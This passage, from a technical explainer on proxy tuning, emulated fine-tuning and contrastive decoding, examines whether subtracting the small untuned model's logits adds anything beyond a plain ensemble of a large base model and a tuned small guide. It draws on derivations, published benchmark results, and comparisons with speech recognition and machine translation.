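# Removing the subtracted model from proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning and contrastive decoding

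## How the next-token scores of several models are combined

Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning are two names for nearly the same way of steering a large language model while it generates text, without changing its weights. Both use a pair of small models: one already tuned for the task, and the same model before tuning. At every step, the method adds the tuned small model's scores for the next word to the large model's scores and subtracts the untuned small model's scores. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) and *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at about the same time. It is useful mostly because tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes far more hardware than tuning one with 7 billion. It also works when the owner of a commercial model lets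 outsiders see its scores but not its weights.

Subtracting a model's scores is unusual. Ensembles, an older and simpler family of methods, also combine the predictions of several useful models, but only by adding or averaging them. It is not obvious how much of proxy tuning's benefit comes from the subtracted model and how much comes from combining two useful models.

### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one raw number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

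p(x) = exp(z_x) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_x is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes the probabilities. For example, doubling the logits squares each probability before they are rescaled to sum to 1, which shifts probability towards the tokens that were already more likely.

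Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text and the model computes new logits for the next position.

Developers usually train such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on a large and varied body of text. In tuning (or fine-tuning), it trains further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions or solved maths problems. Tuning makes a large practical difference. On AlpacaFarm, a test of open-ended instructions, Liu and colleagues recorded a win rate of 3.7% for the pretrained Llama-2 70B and 90.4% for the chat version its developer had tuned.

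### The formula with the subtraction

Three models appear throughout. L is the large base model, pretrained but not tuned for the task. G is the guide, the small tuned model. S is the small untuned model, which is the guide before its tuning. The same letters also stand for the models' logits at a given position, and p_L, p_G and p_S for the probabilities. Proxy tuning then draws the next token from

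softmax(L + G − S)

When Liu and colleagues used the method to make a model follow instructions, L was Llama-2 13B or 70B, G was the 7B chat model and S was the plain 7B model. Since adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, the formula has an equivalent form:

p(x) ∝ p_L(x) · p_G(x) / p_S(x)

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". A token's combined probability is higher than the large model's own estimate when tuning raised that token's probability in the small model more than it raised those of other tokens. G − S is the tuning difference, and the subtracted S alone is the contrast term.

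The equation comes from earlier work on keeping insults and slurs out of generated text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wrote it as softmax(L + α(G − S)), where α sets the strength of the steering. They trained the subtracted model on toxic comments, so that subtracting it would push the output away from toxicity, and the added model on non-toxic comments from the same source. Proxy tuning kept the equation but replaced the toxic model with the small untuned model. *DExperts* is therefore a weak guide to what the contrast term does in proxy tuning, because subtracting a model of toxic text has an obvious purpose that subtracting an ordinary pretrained model lacks.

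Emulated fine-tuning uses log probabilities where proxy tuning uses logits. The results are identical because a token's log probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, and softmax ignores such constants. Mitchell and colleagues call G − S the "behavior delta", and they call the case where L is bigger than the small pair "up-scaling". They derive the formula by treating tuning as maximizing a reward with a penalty for straying from the pretrained model. Their derivation applies to whole responses, but rescaling over every possible response is infeasible, so they rescale one token at a time as an approximation.

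More recently, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* to steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 1.5-billion-parameter guide trained to reason at length. Their formula is the *DExperts* formula with α set to 1, but they write S for the guide and S₀ for the untuned small model.

Adding scores token by token makes sense only if all three models share a vocabulary, so the method was long limited to models with matching tokenizers. Zhang and colleagues get around this by matching each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) converts each model into one that predicts the next byte, so that all the models score the same small set of options.

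### Combining two models without subtracting

Removing the subtracted term S from the formula leaves a logit ensemble, which can be a sum, softmax(L + G), or an average, softmax((L + G)/2). The sum gives probabilities proportional to the product p_L · p_G, and the average gives probabilities proportional to the square root of that product. Greedy decoding picks the same token from either, but sampling differs because the sum's logits are twice as large, which makes its distribution more concentrated.

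The weights in L + G − S add up to one (1 + 1 − 1), so if all three models agree exactly, the output is the prediction they share. Removing S leaves L + G, whose weights add up to two, so if both models agree exactly, the output is sharper than the prediction they share. Removing S therefore makes sampling less random as well as removing the contrast term. Averaging L and G restores the lost randomness but halves the weight on each.

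A probability ensemble averages after softmax instead of before it:

p(x) = (p_L(x) + p_G(x)) / 2

*CombLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre, 2023) combines a 30-billion-parameter model with a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter one in this way. It also tests a fixed unequal weighting, and weightings that a small neural network sets for each position. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a simplified version as a baseline, averaging only the top five tokens of each model.

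Multiplying two models' probabilities lets either model rule out a token by giving it a probability near zero. Averaging them with equal weights does not, because a token that one model rates at 60% keeps at least 30% regardless of the other model's probability.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The correct answer is Paris. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but lacks the information to choose the right one, while the large base model has that information but may give the year of his birth instead. The table uses invented probabilities for two versions of this example to show when the subtraction matters.

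| | Case A: Paris | Boston | 1955 | Case B: Paris | Boston | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model L | 35% | 5% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Guide G | 45% | 49% | 6% | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| Small untuned model S | 25% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Proxy tuning, L + G − S | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Logit ensemble, L + G | 72% | 11% | 17% | 23% | 9% | 68% |
| Probability ensemble | 40% | 27% | 33% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

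Neither L nor G ranks Paris first in either case. In case A, every combination does, with or without S, because L gives Boston a very low probability and G gives the year a very low probability. In case B, L gives the year such a high probability that G cannot offset it, and both ensembles answer "1955". Proxy tuning still answers "Paris", because S favours the year as strongly as L does and dividing by p_S cancels this shared preference. Both cases are easy to imagine in real text, but how often each occurs has to be measured.

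### Contrastive decoding, and two meanings of "expert"

A related method subtracts a small model without any tuning. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) take a large pretrained model and a much smaller one, which they call the amateur, and look for text that maximises the difference between the two models' log probabilities, L − S in the present notation. They reason that faults such as repetition are more common in small models than in large ones, so a token is probably good if the large model gives it a much higher probability than the small model does.

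Scoring tokens by the difference L − S alone can fail in two ways. In an example from Li and colleagues, the nonsense token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model, but it gets the highest score because it is far less likely still under the small model. The difference can also score an obvious token too low. After "unic", both models are about 99% sure of the ending "orn", so its score is almost zero and worse continuations overtake it. Li and colleagues therefore add a plausibility mask, which excludes any token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. After "unic", the cutoff is about 9.9%, and all the other tokens together have only about 1%, so only "orn" remains.

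O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the score as

(1 + β)L − βS

with the same mask, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting β to zero returns the larger model, and as β grows the ranking approaches that of the original L − S. The expression also equals L + β(L − S), which is the *DExperts* equation with the large model in the guide's place as well as its own, as O'Brien and Lewis point out. Proxy tuning has no such mask, so it can lift a token that the large base model considered very unlikely. Liu and colleagues saw this when they steered large models with a guide tuned on maths problems whose solutions end in four hash signs and the answer. More than 99.7% of the outputs followed that format, which only the guide had seen in tuning.

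These papers use conflicting terms and notation. The "expert" is the small tuned model, G, in proxy tuning but the large untuned model, L, in contrastive decoding. The small untuned model is called the "anti-expert" in the proxy tuning literature and the "amateur" in contrastive decoding. The symbol α is the steering strength in *DExperts* and proxy tuning but the mask threshold in contrastive decoding.

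| Method | Combined score | In probabilities, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning | L + G − S | p_L · p_G / p_S |
| Logit ensemble, summed | L + G | p_L · p_G |
| Logit ensemble, averaged | (L + G)/2 | √(p_L · p_G) |
| Probability ensemble | (works on probabilities only) | (p_L + p_G)/2 |
| Contrastive decoding, with mask | (1 + β)L − βS | p_L · (p_L / p_S)^β |

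### What happens at the limits

Suppose first that the large base model is the same as the small untuned one, so L = S. Then L and S cancel, and proxy tuning returns the guide's scores exactly. Mitchell and colleagues note that emulated fine-tuning likewise reduces to sampling from the original tuned model when the models are the same size. In this case, a logit ensemble computes G + S, which blends the guide with its untuned version.

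Suppose that tuning changed nothing, so that G equals S. Proxy tuning then returns the large base model exactly, while an ensemble mixes it with a weaker model, which may make the predictions worse. Ormazabal and colleagues measured this case for the probability ensemble, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). On Amazon reviews, their large model had a perplexity of 20.37 alone and 21.12 when averaged with the untuned small model. Proxy tuning with that small model as G and S would have left the perplexity at 20.37.

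In the third limit, the contrast term drops out. If S is flat, giving every token the same logit, subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, so proxy tuning and the summed logit ensemble are the same method. Under greedy decoding, it is enough for S to give roughly equal logits to the few tokens that could plausibly score highest. Li and colleagues describe the counterpart in contrastive decoding, where a flat amateur leaves plain maximisation of the larger model's probability.

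The condition can be exact. Let a be the token that L + G ranks first and b any other token. Subtracting S puts b above a only if

S_a − S_b > (L_a + G_a) − (L_b + G_b)

In words, the ratio of a's probability to b's must be higher under the small untuned model than under the ensemble. In case B above, the ratio of "1955" to "Paris" is about 3 to 1 under the ensemble and 8 to 1 under S, so the answer flips. Where no rival token meets the condition, greedy proxy tuning and the greedy logit ensemble choose the same token, given the same text so far. One early flip can still change all the text that follows.

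### Two ways to group the same terms

The usual reading of the formula is L + (G − S): take a large model and add what tuning changed in a small one. Liu and colleagues observe that the terms can just as well stand in another order:

G + (L − S)

Now the starting point is the guide, which can already do the task. The correction L − S is the difference between two pretrained models of different sizes, neither of which has been tuned, as in contrastive decoding. On this reading, the correction gives the guide whatever the larger pretraining run added. Mitchell and colleagues take a similar view when they compare their method with contrastive decoding, treating the difference between the large and small pretrained models as a weight to apply to a third model's predictions.

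Both groupings give the same output for every token, so no experiment on the complete formula can distinguish them, but they suggest different explanations when it fails. With a 7B guide specialised in Python code, Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuned Llama-2 13B solved 65.7% of the problems in one coding benchmark within ten attempts, while the guide alone solved 68.9%. They explain the shortfall through the second grouping: the contrast between the general 13B and 7B models added nothing useful to a model already specialised in code. The groupings are symmetric only when the strength α is exactly one. With any other α, the formula regroups as αG + (L − αS), and the correction is no longer just the difference between model sizes.

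A third grouping, (L + G) − S, is a logit ensemble with one more model subtracted. The subtracted model needs an extra forward pass for every token, and a user who has only the tuned version of the small model cannot compute this term. In a timing test by Fei and colleagues on 100 maths problems, their average ensemble took 3,026 seconds and proxy tuning took 5,330, both run through API calls without caching.

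The method's proponents report large gains. Liu and colleagues closed 88% of the gap between Llama-2 70B and its directly tuned version, averaged over five evaluations. Zhang and colleagues raised average performance on six reasoning benchmarks by 21.5% relative to the large model and by 28.3% relative to the guide. Hayase and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B models and reached 76.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the large model alone scored 55.3% and the guide 51.9%. But a good ensemble also beats both the large model and the guide. On the Amazon reviews, Ormazabal and colleagues took a plain average of the large model and a tuned small model, without subtracting anything, and reached a perplexity of 15.88, against 17.00 for the small model alone and 20.37 for the large one. It is therefore unclear which of the gains reported for L + G − S depend on subtracting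 S.

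## The case that the subtraction isolates what tuning changed

The usual argument for subtracting S starts from the view, which Mitchell and colleagues adopt, that tuning maximises reward with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The formula L + G − S follows in a few steps, only one of which could be false.

### From a reward to the formula

Let y stand for a whole response. Every probability below also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out. Tuning the small model S then means finding the distribution p that maximises

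E_p[r(y)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_S)

The first term is the average reward r of responses drawn from p. The second is a penalty for differing from the pretrained model p_S, and λ sets its strength. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p(y)/p_S(y)). It is zero when p and p_S are identical and positive otherwise.

This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

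−λ · KL(p ‖ p\*) + λ log Z

where p\*(y) = p_S(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

and Z is the sum of p_S(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses. Z does not depend on p, so the best choice is the one that brings the divergence to zero, which is p = p\*. The ideal tuned model is therefore the pretrained model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

The next step runs the same equation backwards. Suppose that S and its tuned version G already exist, and nobody knows what reward, if any, the tuning used. Define the reward as

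r(y) = λ · log(p_G(y) / p_S(y))

Substituting this log ratio into the solution gives p_S · (p_G / p_S) = p_G, with Z = 1. Mitchell and colleagues call the log ratio the implicit reward. It exists for any tuned model, including the Vicuna models in their experiments, which were trained to imitate ChatGPT conversations without a reward. So for the small pair, G − S by definition captures what tuning changed.

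The claim that could fail comes with the larger model. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Reward Tuning*, set it out as a second maximisation, which keeps the small pair's reward but measures the penalty from L instead of S:

E_p[log(p_G(y) / p_S(y))] − KL(p ‖ p_L)

By the same algebra, the solution is proportional to p_L · p_G / p_S, or L + G − S in logits. This step assumes that the reward inferred from a small model's tuning is also right for a large model. If the second problem uses a different penalty strength from the first, the tuning difference is multiplied by a weight other than one, which is the α in *DExperts*.

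The derivation also describes the plain ensemble. If the reward in the second problem is log p_G instead of log(p_G/p_S), the solution is p_L · p_G, the summed logit ensemble. Both methods keep L as the anchor, but proxy tuning rewards only responses that tuning made more likely, while the ensemble rewards any response to which the guide assigns high probability, including those that were just as likely before tuning.

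The remaining step is the token-by-token approximation, which avoids computing Z but does not account for what can follow each token. In the exact solution, a token would gain weight if it could lead to many highly rewarded responses and lose weight if it could not. When L and S are the same model, the omitted factor is exactly one, so the approximation is exact. For models of different sizes, the error is as hard to compute as Z. An ensemble defined over whole responses would need the same approximation, so this weakness does not favour either method.

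Chijiwa and colleagues prove that if the divergence between the old and new pretrained models is at most ε, and no token's exponentiated reward is too far above the average, then the divergence between the two resulting tuned models is at most of order √ε. A user who swaps in a close relative of S can therefore expect similar behaviour. But people use a 70B model because it differs from the 7B one, and the bound becomes looser as that difference grows.

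### Counting pretraining twice

A second argument needs no rewards. Write D for the tuning difference, so that G = S + D. Substituting this into the formulas gives:

- logit ensemble, summed: L + G = L + S + D
- logit ensemble, averaged: (L + G)/2 = (L + S + D)/2
- proxy tuning: L + G − S = L + D

An ensemble of L and the guide thus combines L, the small model before tuning (S), and the change that tuning made to S. Both L and S learned which words and facts are likely from pretraining, but S is smaller and usually learned less. Adding the guide's full output counts pretraining twice, and subtracting S removes the weaker of the two contributions.

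The birthplace question from Mitchell and colleagues illustrates the harm this could do. In the earlier version of the example, the ensembles answered with a year, but with other invented numbers they can name the wrong city.

| | A year | Paris (correct) | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model L | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Small untuned model S | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Guide G | 4% | 24% | 72% |
| Proxy tuning, L + G − S | 3% | 78% | 19% |
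| Logit ensemble, L + G | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| Probability ensemble | 27% | 32% | 41% |

Here tuning trained the small model to answer only with a place. It multiplied the probability of each city by 2.4 and divided the year's by 15. The guide still gives Boston three times the probability of Paris, as S did before tuning. That error comes from pretraining, and the subtraction removes it from D.

The large model gives Paris four times the probability of Boston. Proxy tuning keeps those four-to-one odds because subtracting the small untuned model's logits cancels the error it shares with the guide. The logit ensemble leaves the guide's error in, which lowers the odds to four to three. Averaging the probabilities puts Boston ahead, because the guide is far more confident in Boston than the large model is in Paris.

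The logit ensemble still gets the right answer, but only because L gives Paris more than three times the probability of Boston. If that ratio is a little lower, with L giving 50% to the year, 35% to Paris and 15% to Boston, the ensemble picks Boston, with 51% against 40% for Paris. Proxy tuning still picks Paris, with 68%.

The example is built to favour subtraction, because the small model S is wrong, the large model L is right, and tuning changed only the form of the answer. Where S is right and L is wrong, the extra copy of S would help. Whether the double counting does harm on balance depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

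### Earlier uses of the same correction

Speech recognition researchers encountered the double-counting problem before proxy tuning existed. A recogniser trained on recordings and their transcripts learns how words sound and also which word sequences are common in those transcripts. To adapt it to a new kind of speech, engineers often add the scores of a language model trained on matching text. This technique, called shallow fusion, subtracts nothing, so the word-sequence patterns the recogniser learned from its original transcripts still affect the total score alongside those from the new model.

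By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given a recording is proportional to the probability of the recording given the text, multiplied by the prior probability of the text. A recogniser can therefore be adapted to a new domain by dividing by the old domain's prior and multiplying by the new one's. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020) does this by subtracting the scores of a language model for the old domain and adding those of a model for the new one. In experiments that adapted a recogniser trained on YouTube speech to voice search, first without any voice-search recordings and then with limited amounts of them, the density ratio beat shallow fusion in every scenario.

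The recogniser corresponds to the guide here, the new language model to L and the old one to S. But S is less closely matched to the guide than in proxy tuning, where S is the model from which the guide was tuned. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) points out that the subtracted language model is a separate network trained on the recogniser's transcripts, so it only estimates the expectations inside the recogniser. One practical reason shallow fusion omits the correction, according to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), is that the recogniser's own prior is intractable to compute exactly.

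Machine translation offers a closer test, because *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports scores with and without the subtraction. It applies a translation model trained on one kind of text, such as law, to another, such as medicine. One method adds a language model trained on the new kind of text. The other adds the same language model and subtracts one trained on the old kind. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better).

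| Training text → test text | Translation model alone | Adding the new-domain model | Adding it and subtracting the old-domain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law → medicine | 13.60 | 13.74 | 16.39 |
| Law → IT | 4.34 | 4.41 | 5.49 |
| Medicine → law | 4.57 | 4.54 | 5.89 |
| IT → medicine | 8.56 | 8.15 | 10.29 |
| General → TED talks (from German) | 24.00 | 24.03 | 25.53 |

The subtraction helped in all eight of Dou and colleagues' settings, five of which appear here. On average, adding the new-domain model alone barely changed the score, while adding it with the subtraction raised the score by 1.7 points. They also checked the assumption behind the method by comparing the shift between two translation models with the shift between two language models, for 100 words common in both legal and medical text. The shifts were roughly correlated.

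This is good evidence that a subtracted model can matter a great deal, but the setting puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. The added language model is not given the sentence to be translated, so it cannot do the task on its own, whereas a chat model used as a guide can. The two methods may also have given the added model different weights. The advantage of including the old-domain model shrank to about half a point on average when Dou and colleagues trained a network to combine the models' internal states instead of adding their scores. That network could also use the old-domain model in ways other than subtraction.

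### Proxy tuning's results

Liu and colleagues ran their instruction-following tests with the 7B chat model as guide, using greedy decoding and no worked examples in the prompts. Proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap at 70B and 91% at 13B. This share is the proxy-tuned model's gain over the large base model, divided by the gain from tuning the large model directly. These are the 70B scores behind the average, in percent.

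| Test | Large base model | Guide alone (7B) | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic outputs (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

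The pattern fits the idea that the large model supplies knowledge and the tuning difference supplies behaviour. On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned one, though its answers were slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, which proxy tuning leaves intact.

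However, the large base model is a weak baseline. It fails many of these tests because it does not respond to instructions, and the guide fixes that. By the same measure, the guide alone closes about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B. Proxy tuning therefore adds around 4 percentage points at 13B and 12 at 70B. A plain ensemble would have to match this smaller gain over the guide.

The large model seems to contribute more when the guides are tuned on specific tasks. Liu and colleagues trained 7B guides on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Steering the 70B model with these guides gave 62.7% on TriviaQA and 53.9% on GSM8K, against 55.8% and 40.6% for the guides alone. On average, steering closed 87% of the gap to direct tuning, while the guides alone closed 56% by the same calculation. With a 13B model, steering gave almost no benefit on TriviaQA, scoring 55.9% against 55.8%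 for the guide alone.

Proxy tuning closed 98% of the gap on TriviaQA when compared with full tuning of the 70B model, which reached only 63.1%. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and it reached 75.3%. Measured against that score, proxy tuning closed 58% of the gap.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also reports which tokens proxy tuning affects most. In the 13B model's GSM8K solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it writes the result. On TruthfulQA, the probability of words such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While" rose most. Proxy tuning changed the large model's top choice at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test. These results fit the view that tuning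 mostly changes style and the approach to a problem. But they come from comparing the proxy-tuned model with the large base model, and adding the guide without subtracting anything might well affect the same tokens.

The difference G − S included the effect of different prompts as well as the effect of tuning, which complicates the claim that it isolates tuning. The chat guide received its prompt wrapped in the markers used in its training, and on TruthfulQA it also received a system message asking for honest, careful answers. The other two models received the plain prompt. Liu and colleagues report that the system message improves the chat models dramatically.

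### Emulated fine-tuning's results

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to separate the effects of scaling up pretraining from the effects of scaling up tuning. They steered a large pretrained model with a small tuned model and its untuned version. They also did the reverse, which they call down-scaling, by adding the difference between a large tuned model and its untuned version to a small pretrained model. If behaviour comes from the tuning difference and knowledge from the pretrained model, using the large pretrained model should mainly improve factual accuracy, and using the large model's tuning difference should mainly improve helpfulness.

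They used models from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, with 256 prompts from a set of everyday requests to an assistant and 256 from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each response and estimated how likely a very critical user would be to find it fully satisfactory. On the resulting scale, 0 is the small tuned model's score and 1 is the large tuned model's. Mitchell and colleagues report these averages:

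| Combination | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, small tuning difference (up-scaling) | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Small pretrained model, large tuning difference (down-scaling) | 0.31 | 0.73 |

The two rows mirror each other much as the theory predicts. Up-scaling improved on the small tuned model in factuality (by 0.43 to 1.04) and helpfulness (by 0.09 to 0.40) for every model family and both sets of prompts.

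The six results average 0.31, though, only if two negative scores count as zero. As measured, they average −0.35. Down-scaled Falcon scored −2.39 and −1.53 on factuality, far worse than the small tuned model. Mitchell and colleagues ran the 180B Falcon models at reduced numerical precision in this test and say that this probably affected quality. The corrected average makes the contrast in factuality sharper, but it also shows that moving a tuning difference between models can do damage.

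GPT-4's judgments also add uncertainty. On 100 responses, it agreed with human raters only 61% of the time about whether a response contained any factual error. When the researchers examined 30 disagreements closely, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

The conversation tests did not include the large pretrained model alone, but a coding benchmark, HumanEval, did. The 7B chat model solved 12.8% of the problems, the untuned 70B model 20.7%, the combination 22.0%, and the directly tuned 70B model 28.0%. The combination solved only two more of the 164 problems than the untuned 70B model.

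Mitchell and colleagues then multiplied the correction L − S by 1.5 before adding it to G. The solve rate rose to 25.6%, and answers to the forum questions contained fewer factual errors but were somewhat less helpful. Because the multiplier increases the weights of both L and S, this experiment cannot separate the benefit of subtracting more of S from the benefit of giving L more weight.

Subtraction can also inflate the score of a token to which S gives an extremely low probability, as in the "NetMessage" example. To limit this, Mitchell and colleagues applied the correction L − S only to the guide's most likely tokens. With a cutoff covering 95% of the guide's probability, errors per response fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but with cutoffs of 90% and 80% they rose to about 0.35. Helpfulness hardly changed. Inflated scores do not seem to have been a serious problem in these tests.

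Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues tried the obvious control, which is to drop S and combine L with G. It is absent from their main experiments and appendices, including Liu and colleagues' tests on code and on GPT-3.5. Their results show that L + G − S beats the guide in most settings, but without that control they cannot show that subtracting S is the reason.

### Whether a tuning difference carries over to a larger model

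The derivation assumes that tuning would change a large model in much the same way as it changed a small one. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption for models that learned mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They had Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes, each with a version trained this way, so they could compare the tuning differences directly.

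First they took 50 solutions written by the reinforcement-trained 32B model and checked, token by token, whether the untuned 32B model would have made the same top choice. It would have 95.2% of the time, and the two differed mostly where the trained model checked its work or tried another approach. If tuning changes so few choices, a small model might learn the same changes as a large one.

They then used the proxy tuning formula to steer large models with pairs of small models on six maths benchmarks. The table gives the average share of the gap to direct training that steering recovered. The last column gives the same measure for the guides' own scores.

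| Large base model | Small pair | Proxy tuning | Guide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 14B | 84.8% | 65% |
| 32B | 7B | 63.4% | 30% |
| 14B | 7B | 83.9% | 69% |

The gains over the guide are real, and the 7B pair added most to the largest model. The 32B model steered by the 14B pair beat the 14B guide on all six benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues also found that recovery was higher where the tuning differences of different-sized models pointed in more similar directions, as we would expect if the subtraction isolates what tuning changed. But a guide closer in size to the steered model is usually also stronger, which would help a plain ensemble too.

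Another of their measurements fits this account less well. When they repeated the token-by-token check with the steered model, it agreed with the directly trained model 96.4% of the time, compared with 95.2% without steering, so steering removed only about a quarter of the disagreements. The method can therefore recover most of the accuracy without reproducing most of what direct training would have done, and high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the small model's changes are the ones the large model needed.

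Chijiwa and colleagues approached the same assumption by learning the reward directly. They trained a network R so that S + R, rather than R alone, would predict the right answers, then replaced S with a different pretrained model, L. The final formula, L + R, needs no subtraction because R's training already accounted for what S contributes. On instruction following, maths and image classification, this method performed about as well as emulated fine-tuning and ran two models instead of three.

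The most informative result came from a variant that pushed R towards giving every option the same score. This generally made R less accurate on its own, yet the combination of R with a new pretrained model did not get worse, and sometimes improved. If the benefit came only from pooling two capable models, weakening one should usually hurt, whereas a correction can be useful without being able to do the task alone. The best setting varied between tasks and models, and R is a trained correction rather than the difference between two existing models, so the finding supports the principle more than it supports proxy tuning itself.

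Ouyang and colleagues support the transfer view, but they use the other explanation for one of their results. When they sampled up to 32 answers per problem, their steered 32B model solved at least as many problems as the directly trained one on every benchmark. They suggest that this is because steering implicitly ensembles what the different models know.

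## The case that combining a large model with a tuned small one is enough

If steering works partly as an ensemble, as Ouyang and colleagues suggest, the ensemble might account for most of the benefit. The guide is tuned for the task, the large base model contributes knowledge, and adding their scores may be enough to combine them. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe up-scaling as essentially an ensemble of a small tuned model and a larger pretrained one.

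### Why pooling two models can help

Pooling helps when two models make different mistakes. If L gives two tokens similar probabilities and G strongly favours the right one, the combination picks the right one. The same holds with the roles reversed.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, worked out when adding logits is the best possible way to combine two classifiers. Both must be calibrated, meaning that answers they rate at 10% turn out right about 10% of the time. The possible answers must be equally common, and the two outputs must be independent of each other given the right answer. Bayes' rule then gives

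p(x | both models) ∝ p_L(x) · p_G(x)

which is the summed logit ensemble. If some answers are more common than others, the same rule gives

p(x | both models) ∝ p_L(x) · p_G(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is how common x is before either model's evidence comes in. Some tokens are far more common than others, so the rule calls for dividing by something, and p_S is an obvious candidate. This is the double-counting argument in another form. But the independence condition fails too, because L and G learned from much the same kind of text, and nothing in the proof makes p_S the right divisor.

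Kumar and colleagues also show that, without calibration, multiplying all of one model's logits by a large number leaves its own top choice unchanged but makes it outweigh the other model in the sum. A guide that tuning has made overconfident would therefore dominate a logit ensemble, even if both models had equal weights.

One set of experiments paired a standard classifier with one built to cope with unfamiliar data, calibrated both, and averaged their probabilities. Across eleven datasets, the average was right 90.3% of the time on familiar data, against 88.7% for the better single model, and 74.5% of the time on unfamiliar data, against 72.3%. Adding logits was slightly less reliable than averaging probabilities on the unfamiliar data.

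### What averaging guarantees

Averaging two models also limits how much a bad one can increase log loss, which is −log p(x), where x is the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average log loss over a text.

Take the equal probability average, p_A = (p_L + p_G)/2. An average of two positive numbers is at least half the larger one, so

p_A(x) ≥ ½ · max(p_L(x), p_G(x))

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

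−log p_A(x) ≤ min(−log p_L(x), −log p_G(x)) + log 2

The average's log loss on any token is therefore at most log 2, about 0.69, higher than that of whichever model did better on that token. Over a whole text, its perplexity is at most twice that of the better model. That doubling would still be a serious loss, and the bound does not guarantee any improvement over the better model.

The second bound concerns the averaged logit ensemble, which is the geometric mean of the two distributions, rescaled:

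p_B(x) = √(p_L(x) · p_G(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ_v √(p_L(v) · p_G(v))

Its log loss is

−log p_B(x) = ½ · (−log p_L(x) − log p_G(x)) + log Z

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so each term in Z is at most (p_L(v) + p_G(v))/2. The sum of these arithmetic means over the vocabulary is one, so Z is at most one and log Z is at most zero. The ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than the average of the two models' losses. *Pooling Probability Distributions and the Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) gives the same result for unequal weights.

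The more the models disagree, the smaller Z is and the further the ensemble's loss falls below the models' average loss. Suppose L gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and G gives them 10% and 90%. Then Z is 0.6, and the ensemble's loss is 0.69 whichever token is right, while the two models' losses average 1.20. But the better model's loss is 0.11, so an ensemble can do better than the average and still do worse than one of its models.

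The summed logit ensemble, L + G, has no such guarantee. If both models assign 10% probability to the right token and 90% to a wrong one, each has a loss of 2.30, but the ensemble assigns the right token only 1.2% and has a loss of 4.41. Proxy tuning satisfies neither bound, because dividing by p_S can raise or lower a token's probability by any factor.

### CombLM's ensembles and their control

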